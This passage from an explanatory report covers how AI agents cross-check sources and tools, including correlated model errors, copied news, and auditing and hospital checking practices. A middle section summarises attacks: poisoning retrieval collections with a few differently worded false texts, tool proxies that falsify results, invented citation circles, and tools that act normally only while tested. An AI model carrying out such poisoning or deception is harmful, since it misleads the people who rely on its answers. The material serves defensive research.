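*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a similar procedure for agents that browse the web on their own, where the harness can't record each tool call. The system fetches every cited page again, repeats calculations, checks that dates make sense and, for high-stakes claims, queries an independent source. If an agent reports that a share closed at $150 and a finance service gives $148.50, the system flags the 1% gap. Flagging a gap that small is reasonable for a closing price, but two correct water figures could easily differ by that much. The checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, and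 in Basu's evaluation, fetching pages again exposed 78.4% of invented web addresses.

### What makes two sources independent

Different names, web addresses and wordings don't make two sources independent, because a common cause of error often lies further back:

| Common cause | How both figures go wrong together | A source without this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same upstream dataset | Two websites take 255,000 from the utility's published table | The billing company's records |
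| Same text | Several newspapers print one press release | An article with its own data |
| Same search index | Two searches return the same outdated page | The utility's current page, opened directly |
| Same backend | Two tools query one database, which ignores the "households" filter | The individual accounts, which the agent filters itself |
| Same model reading both pages | The model takes "water supplied" to mean household use on each page | A program that reads a labelled field |

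The last column applies only to the error in its row. The billing records don't contain the copying error, but if the meters run fast, the bills and the published table are both too high. An agent therefore has to know which error it is checking for before it can say whether two sources are independent.

According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three agents in a team may provide much less independent information than three separate sources would if they share a model family, a document collection, an upstream tool or an intermediate text. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which one model writes a set of instructions for agents, infers what the instructions should achieve, makes up examples and judges the results. If the model misunderstood the goal, every favourable assessment can be based on the same misunderstanding.

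The copying error in the water example shows that agreement between sources can be weak evidence. An agent reads 255,000 in the utility's table, then finds the same number in a newspaper, on a price comparison site and on the town's own website. All four figures match because they come from one person who typed a 5 instead of a 2. The billing records alone would have exposed the error.

### How much a match is worth

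Let each source be wrong with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. If an error counts as 1 and a correct result as 0, each source has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance is the chance that both are wrong minus *p*², and the correlation is the covariance divided by the variance. Solving for the chance that both are wrong gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

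If two sources are each wrong with probability *p* = 0.1, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent (*r* = 0) and 5.5% of the time when their errors are moderately correlated (*r* = 0.5). The correlation makes them wrong together more than five times as often.

One model that produces this formula has the sources copy a single origin on a share *r* of all questions and err separately on the rest. It extends easily to more sources. For *p* = 0.1:

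| Correlation *r* | Two sources both wrong | Wrong after two sources match | Majority of three wrong | Majority of very many wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The top row illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem, as Raja (2026) states it in *Grading the Narrators*, is that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. This no longer holds when votes are correlated. In the model above, the error never falls below *r* × *p*, however many sources the agent consults.

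The column for matching sources assumes that two wrong sources always give the same wrong figure. Copies do, but independent mistakes can produce any number. If two independent wrong sources gave the same figure only one time in a hundred, the 1.2% would fall to about 0.01%. An exact match between independent sources is therefore very strong evidence that the figure is right. When two sources give the same odd wrong number, they almost certainly got it from the same place.

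Another formula covers numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with equal spread and correlation *ρ*. In that case *k* sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a result that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from Clemen and Winkler. At *ρ* = 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than two.

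### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same requirements, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's output. The method is only as reliable as promised if the programs fail on different inputs, but software engineers who tried it ran into shared errors.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs without discussing them with each other. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify, and then ran on a million random inputs alongside a well-tested reference program. To avoid false alarms from rounding, all the students used the same function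 to compare decimal numbers.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but on some inputs eight programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of inputs on which at least two programs would fail if failures were independent, but the observed number was 1,255. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the hardest.

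Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the entry test. According to Shape of Code, if the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual counts were 426, 424 and 424. The failures came from a few bugs that recurred in programs that otherwise looked different. Even so, majority votes among three programs were on average more reliable than single programs.

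Each experiment used a single requirements document, which could itself cause shared mistakes. Shape of Code mentions this suspicion, but its author knows of no published study that tests it.

### Asking another language model

Developers often use a second model to check the first, assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

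Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size. A model that judges other models' answers therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

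A vote among many models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for tool use, because the models answered from memory. Two models that read different documents could make different errors. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a model adopts a source's error more often when the error matches an answer the model already finds plausible. An agent may therefore be least critical of a second source that makes the same mistake it does.

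### Copies among search results

Web searches return many copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. That is a lower bound, because the sample often lacked the other version of a copied article. Of 150 linked pairs it examined, 52 were copies of the same news agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were licensed content, 8 reproduced a press release and one republished another outlet's article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

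They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, after showing them reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
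| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, but without one it accepted every false claim that came in three wordings. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the reports persuaded them but did not help them tell true claims from false ones.

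Showing the model only one report from each group of copies worked better than a note. On 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, this cut phi4's acceptance of copied false claims from between 57% and 67% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. The program that groups the articles looks for shared runs of five words. It found 92% of reprints that the researchers had shortened as newspapers do, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checks whether the later article adds new names, recognised most of the reworded articles but only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source.

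Bara proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) that no rule based only on the reports can correctly handle both copied reports and independent confirmations, because the two can look identical but require different conclusions.

Search assistants also cite copies as if they were separate sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had passed the service's own correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that didn't trace back to at least two independent origins. *Super Research* (2026) checks whether one reference accounts for too many of a report's citations. A measure like this would miss ten pages that copy the same text and are each cited once.

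A model may recognise that two sources share an origin and still count them as independent. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 two new papers on a medical claim, one from a trial it had already read about and one from a separate trial. For each of three claims, it identified the independent paper in all ten calls. But when it weighed the evidence in separate calls, it counted the paper from the familiar trial as independent confirmation five times out of five. On each of two further claims, telling it to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to zero. Results for smaller models were mixed, and five claims are too few to give a general rate.

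Counting each source only once can also discard useful evidence. Shao and colleagues simulated sources that each issue three reports, each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports are worth one independent report if they are exact copies, 1.27 if their errors correlate at 0.6, 1.70 at 0.3, and 3 if they err independently. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost perfectly, and their estimates got worse when the reports erred independently. The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates for exact copies but worsened them for independent reports. An agent should therefore discard a reprint but keep a follow-up paper that adds its own data, giving it less than full weight.

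### Cross-checking tools in RIVA

Tools can corroborate each other, as documents can. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether computers in a data centre still match their written specification. They can stop matching when, for example, engineers change settings by hand in an emergency and forget to update the specification. An agent that finds a discrepancy can't easily tell whether the computers or its tools are at fault.

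RIVA divides the work between two agents. The verifier agent picks a property from the specification, such as whether a machine is reachable. The tool generation agent chooses a command, runs it, corrects it if it fails, and records the command, the result and a short interpretation in a shared history. The next time this agent checks the same property, it must use a different tool. The verifier may draw a conclusion only after *K* different tools have produced results. For example, the system could read a program's logs with the standard log tool and then open the log files on the machine directly.

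The researchers ran the system on simulated cloud failures with *K* = 2 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs they made either the log tool or the metrics tool return an empty text without an error. With a faulty tool, RIVA solved 50.0% of the tasks on average and an ordinary single agent 27.3%. The breakdown makes this gain harder to interpret:

| System | All tools work | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
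|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, *K* = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, *K* = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, *K* = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The faults barely hurt the single agent's performance, so RIVA had little to recover. RIVA was already 16 points ahead when all the tools worked. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of that lead to dividing the work between two agents, but with *K* = 1 the same two agents did no better than one. The second tool seems to matter, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to faults. The experiment also didn't include plausible wrong numbers, which are harder to distrust than empty results.

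With *K* = 3, RIVA solved nothing. The test environment rarely offers a third way to check the same property, so the system kept looking until it ran out of steps. The researchers suggest that it should instead continue with lower confidence.

RIVA assumes that different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way, but its own examples show how they could. To test whether a machine is reachable, it might use one tool that pings the machine and another that sends it a message. In the paper's illustration, the ping tool looks up the machine's network address in a table, which can be out of date. If the message tool uses the same outdated table, both tools reach the wrong machine and report success.

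### Tracing a claim to its origin

To find out whether two sources share an origin, an agent can trace each one back to whoever produced the data. Suppose a newspaper article is cited for a figure of 255,000 cubic metres. The agent first opens the article to check that the figure is there, since citations don't always support the claims attached to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search.

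The newspaper article cites the utility's press release, which links to the monthly table. According to a note under the table, staff compile it from the bills. The price comparison site links to the same table, so it adds no evidence beyond the newspaper article. The bills can expose the error because they come one step before it. In general, a source can reveal an error only if its information did not pass through the step where the error arose.

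Some fields make tracing easier. Clinical trials have registration numbers, which Krishna and colleagues used to establish that two papers with different titles described the same trial. Where a page credits nobody, a shared odd number or nearly identical wording suggests a common origin. If the agent finds neither a credit nor such a clue, it shouldn't count the page as a second source. (Human fact-checkers often look instead at what other sites say about a page, a practice called lateral reading.)

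Raja borrows rules for judging chains of sources from Islamic scholars, who for centuries judged sayings attributed to Muhammad by the people who had passed them on. A chain is only as good as its least reliable link, a gap lowers its grade, and only a separate chain can raise it. In Raja's system, the links are web pages, programs and models. On 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system held back every claim that had passed through a link with a failing grade. But when it had to work out the grades of four links from past errors, it got three right and never graded the fourth, which had the most errors, because it had too few examples.

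### When two sources disagree

If the figures differ by more than the tolerance, the agent should first check the alignment again, because a different billing period is not an error. If the gap remains, past reliability can help. Say the database is wrong 10% of the time and the billing records 2%, independently. Leaving out the 0.2% chance that both are wrong, the chance that the database is the one at fault is

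$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.98}{0.10 \times 0.98 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.84$$

With equal error rates it would be 50%, and the disagreement would show only that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems designed for that situation. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set limit, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

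Zhao and colleagues expect a good answer to name the sources on each side of a conflict, then weigh how authoritative, recent and internally consistent each source is. In 12.5% of the Yuanbao answers, the assistant found conflicting evidence but didn't mention it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that deep research agents, which write long reports from many searches, gave one-sided answers to debate questions in 54.7% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the system.

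The agent should group sources by origin before weighing them, or it may favor a claim only because more sources copied it. Metales and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred institutional sources until a less credible source repeated its claim. In the water example, the three websites that give 255,000 count as one source because they all trace back to the published table. Staff compile that table from the billing records, which give 225,000, and the two numbers differ in only one digit. The agent can therefore report 225,000 and add that the published table probably contains a copying error.

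## When an attacker controls several sources

The billing records exposed the copying error because nobody had arranged for the two sources to agree. An attacker who wants the agent to report 238,000 cubic metres can make several sources agree by choosing a figure close enough to the true one to pass a plausibility check, publishing it on several websites, and wording each page differently so that the pages don't look like copies.

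An attacker who controls several sources removes the main reason for trusting a match. With two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, an exact match left only about a 0.01% chance of error. If an attacker controls both sources on one question in a hundred and always makes them give the same wrong figure, the chance that a matching figure is wrong rises to about 1.2%, a hundred times higher. A third and fourth source don't lower that chance if the attacker controls those too.

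### Counting votes among search results

An agent that reads *k* search results can take the answer that most of them give. If every honest page gives the right figure, the vote comes out right as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the *k* pages:

| Results read (*k*) | Attacker's pages among them | Votes for 225,000 | Votes for 238,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
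| 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The search engine's ranking determines which pages count in the vote. A hundred accurate pages about the town's water don't help if the attacker's pages rank above them. Five attacker pages at the top of the results supply every vote at *k* = 5 and half the votes at *k* = 10. Reading 20 results would give the correct figure a 15-to-5 majority, provided that the other 15 pages all state it and the attacker doesn't publish more pages.

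Honest pages also make mistakes, which lowers the number of pages an attacker needs. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, give the general condition. Let *a* be the number of honest pages in the results that support the leading answer, *b* the number that support the runner-up, and *m* the number of attacker's pages. The leading answer is safe only if

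$$a - b > m$$

because the attacker can give all *m* votes to the runner-up. Say that six of ten pages give 225,000, two repeat the copying error of 255,000, and the two lowest-ranked give no figure. The attacker adds three pages that also say 255,000, which push the last three pages out of the top ten. If one of those three gave the right figure, the vote is now 5 to 5. Three pages were enough for a tie, where an attacker facing ten correct pages would need five.

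### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) showed that an attacker can succeed by controlling only a small share of a collection. The paper tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for the *k* texts that best match a question and passes them to a language model. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who heads OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and adds a few texts to the collection. A text works only if it ranks among the top *k* for that question and leads the model to the false answer.

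The researchers added five such texts per question to a collection of 2.7 million, or about one text in 540,000. With *k* = 5, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions, although the attacker could not see the collection, the search program or the model. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the figure was 94% to 100%, depending on the set of questions. An agent that searched in a loop gave the attacker's answer in 52% to 72% of cases.

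Simple defences did not stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because the attacker's five texts were worded differently. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text looks to a language model, could not remove the attacker's texts without also discarding many ordinary ones. With *k* raised to 50, the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions in one dataset, although only about a tenth of the retrieved texts were false. If the other 45 texts had all contained the right answer, a majority vote would have chosen it. Many of them probably didn't, but the result also suggests that a model reading all the texts together doesn't simply pick the most common answer.

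An operator would have trouble noticing the attack. The false texts changed the answers to at most 0.4% of 1,000 other questions, so a routine accuracy test would look normal. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that uses only one text per question and reports that it was more successful than earlier methods.

### Falsified tool environments

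Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, placed a program between agents and their tools that altered what the tools returned. In the first experiment, agents judged 150 real claims as true or false after a search that returned ten results, of which one, three or five were false. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts for five agents together, leaving out cases where the agent abstained:

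| False results among ten | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

Most of the damage came from the first false result, even though the nine correct ones would have outvoted it. False results in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents most often (54.8%), followed by those in an academic style (42.4%) and a gossipy one (36.9%). The agents had no other source to consult, so the experiment measures how they read search results, not how well they cross-check. They also ran on older models, such as GPT-4o. With five false results, five newer models, including GPT-5.2, gave wrong verdicts in 42.5% of cases on average, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 26.3%.

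The second experiment concerns tracing a claim to its origin, which works well against accidental copies. Zhan and colleagues added invented papers that cite one another in a circle to a real citation network of 9,878 papers. An agent that follows these references never reaches a real origin. The older agents opened an invented paper in 59.1% of runs, and in those runs spent about 55% of their lookups on invented papers. The newer models opened one in 72.7% of runs but spent only 36% of their lookups there.

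An agent may have to open an invented paper to find out that it is fake, so opening one is not in itself a mistake. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 also recommended invented papers as key works. Invented papers that named a leading journal or conference drew agents in about twice as often as those that named a made-up one (55.4% against 26.4%). An agent's resistance to one kind of deception barely predicted its resistance to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave the fewest wrong verdicts among the newer models but still entered the circle in 58% of runs.

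A tool can also return normal results for as long as the agent is testing it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, built 1,970 test cases around this idea. In each, an agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final call, such as exporting a shared document. In the malicious cases the final call meets a hidden condition and does harm. Matched safe cases have the same task and the same interface. A guard sees the record and decides whether to run the final call:

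| Guard | Harmful calls it ran | Safe calls it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing guards | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on a structured summary of the record | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the final call only | 4.5% | 89.0% |

Without the trial calls, the guard could hardly tell safe calls from harmful ones and rejected nearly everything, as the last two rows show. Even with the Mistral guard, only about 16% of rejections would be justified if one call in a hundred were harmful. On tools from outside the benchmark, the researchers' guard rejected 25.5% of safe calls and ran 2.4% of harmful ones. ToolShield, which had stopped nothing before, came fairly close, rejecting 26.7% of safe calls and running 8.3% of harmful ones, so the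 ranking of guards depends on the test.

The trained guards also rely on traces that the malicious tool leaves. Their summary counts warnings and mismatches in the trial calls, and in the example that Yan and colleagues print, two of the three trial calls reported a changed checksum (a short code that changes when the data does). The guards would have much less evidence against a tool that left no such traces. The study concerns harmful actions, not wrong figures, but it also shows a weakness of re-querying, because a run of correct results is little evidence that the next one will be correct if an attacker decides when the tool fails.

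### What a cautious agent gives up

The easiest defence is to prompt the agent to scrutinise tool output. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, the attacker's success rate with false search results fell from 41% to 14%. But on unaltered inputs, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 83% to 54%, because they also rejected correct results. A perplexity filter did worse on both measures, with attacks succeeding 22% of the time and agents completing 48% of tasks. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, but a 29-point drop on ordinary tasks is hard to justify unless attacks are common.

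RobustRAG, a system by Xiang and colleagues, gives the model one page at a time and asks it to answer from that page alone or say "I don't know". A false page can then spoil only its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of the system therefore extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in at least a fifth of the answers, or two if ten pages each give an answer. The model then answers again from those keywords without seeing the pages. A second version builds one answer word by word, adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each page separately.

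This design allows a guarantee. For each question, a program works through every answer the system could give if an attacker added *m* pages with any content at any rank. If all of those answers are correct, the question counts as certified. These are the results for Mistral 7B on 100 questions about recent news, with ten pages per question:

| Method | Correct, no attack | Correct, one false page | Certified against any one page |
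|---|---|---|---|
| All pages together | 69% | 16% | None |
| Separate answers, keywords | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| Separate answers, word by word | 62% | 56% | 37% |

The keyword version did not lower the score on these questions, but the word-by-word version lowered it by 7 points. Giving the model three pages at a time removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, since one false page then spoils a group of three. Scores fell more on long answers. On short biographies, which another model scored from 0 to 100, the keyword version lowered Mistral's score from 78.4 to 64.8. The system also took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

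The guarantee holds only for the assumed number of false pages. It shrinks as *m* grows and reaches zero when five of ten pages are false, and five is the number of texts Zou and colleagues added per question. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of a search engine's top results. That is plausible for popular topics, but probably less so for one town's water use in June, which few honest pages mention. Reading pages separately also works only for questions that a single page can answer. If one page gives the volume of water and another gives the population, neither page alone gives the use per person. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

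### Unequal votes and protected sources

An agent can weight each source's vote by its provenance, meaning who published it and how it reached the agent. Suppose the agent reads five pages and counts the utility's own website as three votes. If the attacker controls three of the other four pages, the right figure still wins 4 to 3.

This assumes that the attacker can't fake the signals used to weight sources. Xiang and colleagues don't use a page's rank or date because attackers can manipulate both. A claimed publisher can also be faked, as the invented papers with famous journal names show. An agent would have to check something harder to forge, such as whether the page really came from the utility's web address. Even a real address is less reliable if outsiders can edit the pages. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

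Weighting can also cause errors when nobody attacks, because the agent adopts the favoured source's mistakes. If the utility's website has the copying error and one other page repeats it, 255,000 wins by 4 to 3, whereas an equal vote would have chosen 225,000 by 3 to 2. Zhan and colleagues list provenance tracking among promising defences but don't test it, so their study doesn't measure this drawback.

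The remaining option is an anchor, a source the attacker cannot write to. A model's own memory is one, at least against an attacker who can only add pages. For long answers, the word-by-word version of RobustRAG uses memory when the two leading candidates for the next word are close, taking the word the model would choose without any pages. When Mistral wrote biographies, relying more heavily on memory raised the score guaranteed under attack from about 46 to 51 but lowered the score without an attack from 71 to 63. Memory is a poor anchor for recent facts. Without search, Llama 2 answered 2% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 61% with search.

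For the water question, the billing records are a better check, because someone who publishes web pages can't change them. If the records give 225,000, the agent can ignore any number of pages that give 238,000. But the agent must get the records by a route the attacker doesn't control, because a program like the one in Zhan and colleagues' experiment could alter the figures on the way. An insider at the billing company could also change them at the source. And the records cover only the company's own customers, so for a town it doesn't serve, the agent has to use a vote among pages or abstain.

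## How auditors, fact-checkers and hospital staff check data

Auditors also need records that reach them by a route the audited company doesn't control. Most of the documents that could confirm a company's accounts come from the company itself. Under ISA 505, the international auditing standard on external confirmation, the auditor therefore asks a third party, such as a bank or a customer, for a written answer. The auditor decides whom to ask and what to ask, sends the request, and receives the reply directly, because the company's finance department could alter any letters it handled. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after two Philippine banks disowned documents purporting to show €1.9 billion held on its behalf.

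The request can state the amount and ask the third party to agree, or leave the amount blank. According to ISA 505, someone who sees the amount may agree without looking it up, while blank requests may bring fewer replies because they take more work. A clerk at the billing company can answer "yes" to "Did households use 255,000 cubic metres in June?" without opening a file, but has to open one to answer "How much did households use in June?" Some requests ask for a reply only if the amount is wrong. No reply is then only weak evidence that the amount is right, since the third party may not have read the request.

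### Deciding beforehand what counts as odd

ISA 520 covers analytical procedures, the auditor's version of a plausibility check. Suppose an auditor is testing a water utility's June revenue from households. She multiplies the 225,000 cubic metres on the meter readings by the €2 tariff and expects €450,000. She decides to accept a difference of up to €20,000. The accounts show €480,000, so she has to investigate. The finance director explains that the tariff rose to €2.20 on 11 June. The standard requires evidence for such an explanation, so she looks up the published tariff. Households used 150,000 cubic metres in the last 20 days of June, and the extra €0.20 on each accounts for the full €30,000 difference.

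The auditor must also judge whether the data behind her expectation are reliable, and whether the expectation is precise enough to reveal an error that matters. Neither standard includes measurements of how often these checks catch errors.

Hospital laboratories fix a limit in advance for blood tests, and there the effect is easier to measure. In a delta check, a computer compares each result with the same patient's previous one and holds it for review if the change exceeds the limit. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* traces the method to a 1974 proposal for finding specimens that carry the wrong patient's name. The change is

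$$D = \frac{\text{current result} - \text{previous result}}{\text{previous result}} \times 100\%$$

A large change in a patient's test result can mean that the patient's condition has changed or that something went wrong with the sample, according to the Croatian recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work*. Staff can look up the diagnosis, repeat the measurement or ask for a new sample.

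Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, derived limits from a year of results at a Barcelona hospital. For each substance they collected the changes between consecutive results from the same patient, then set the limits so that 5% of the changes lay below the lower one and 5% above the upper one. They tried the limits on 43 reports that staff had found to be wrong. In 31 of these, fluid from a drip had contaminated the sample, and in 12 the sample had the wrong label. Not every report included every test:

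| Quantity | Limits on the change | Contaminated samples flagged | Mislabelled samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | −19% to +22% | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Creatinine | −25% to +40% | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Glucose | −37% to +68% | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Albumin | −17% to +21% | 9 of 18 | 5 of 5 |
| Haemoglobin | −18% to +20% | 17 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Average size of red blood cells | −4% to +4% | 6 of 30 | 4 of 12 |

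Checking potassium alone flagged 64% of the wrong reports, while checking the first five quantities together flagged all 43. The combination works because contamination and mislabelling affect different quantities. Glucose was good at detecting contamination but poor at detecting wrong labels, and creatinine was the reverse. The last row is surprising because the Croatian recommendations describe red blood cell size as especially suitable for delta checks, since it varies little from day to day, but twelve mislabelled samples are too few for a firm conclusion.

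The perfect score needs some discounting, since staff had already caught all 43 errors by their usual methods and the study doesn't show how many others the limits would find. The study doesn't count false alarms either, but its design implies many. Each limit flags 10% of ordinary changes, so five limits would flag 41% of correct reports if the five quantities varied independently. They don't, so the true figure is probably lower. At 41%, and with one report in a hundred wrong, only about one flag in 40 would point to an error. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro chose the 10% partly based on how many results their staff had time to review. Tighter limits would have caused more false alarms. For example, some studies they cite, based on normal biological variation, allow glucose to change by only about 16%, which would hold back many correct results from patients on a drip.

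A delta check also needs a previous result. Depending on the test, only 46% to 63% of the results had one.

### Typing the same form twice

Clinical trials that collect data on paper can use double data entry, in which two people separately type the same form into a computer, a program compares the two versions, and a third person settles the differences. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines that put the two versions in separate databases, so the second typist's work did not depend on the first's.

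*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Single data entry left errors in 0.29% of fields and double entry in 0.14%. The difference is a rough estimate, because few of the papers compared methods directly and they counted errors in different ways.

If two typists work independently and each gets 0.29% of fields wrong, both will be wrong on about one field in 120,000, and comparing their entries will miss only those where both typed the same wrong value. The pooled rate of 0.14% is much higher, at about one field in 700. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have another source, such as handwriting that both typists misread, a wrong decision by the third person, or differences between the studies.

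Double entry also can't catch errors that are already on the form, because both typists will copy them and their versions will match. Garza and colleagues found an error rate of 6.57% for the step in which someone reads a patient's medical record and picks out the data, more than 20 times the rate for typing. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that between 0.02% and 2.12% of entries at four sites were wrong at first and none after correction, with a supervisor confirming each change. The zero means only that no known disagreements remained, so the data could still have contained errors.

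Double entry may not need a second typist. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry works better than the alternatives whether two people type the data once each or one person types it twice. This makes sense for typing slips, which a person is unlikely to repeat in the same place and which resemble one-time faults in a tool. The paper also found that double entry removed errors in four drug trials but hardly changed the trials' results.

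Checking data against a rule finds some errors more efficiently than rechecking a random sample. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared the two methods on questionnaires. One of 800 randomly chosen questionnaires had a wrong age, compared with 11 of the 416 that an electronic filter flagged. Flagged questionnaires were about 20 times as likely to have a wrong age, although 405 of the flagged ages were right.

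### A second nurse at the bedside

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse goes through the order, the drug and the dose without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second part of the answer, such as the drug's name.

At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared each dose with the patient's records. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the procedure step by step. The nurses did only 36 of these checks independently. In 3,296 cases they primed the second nurse with information, and in the other 231 they left out all or part of the check. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a second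 check and 71 per 100 without one. Errors included any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many were minor. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

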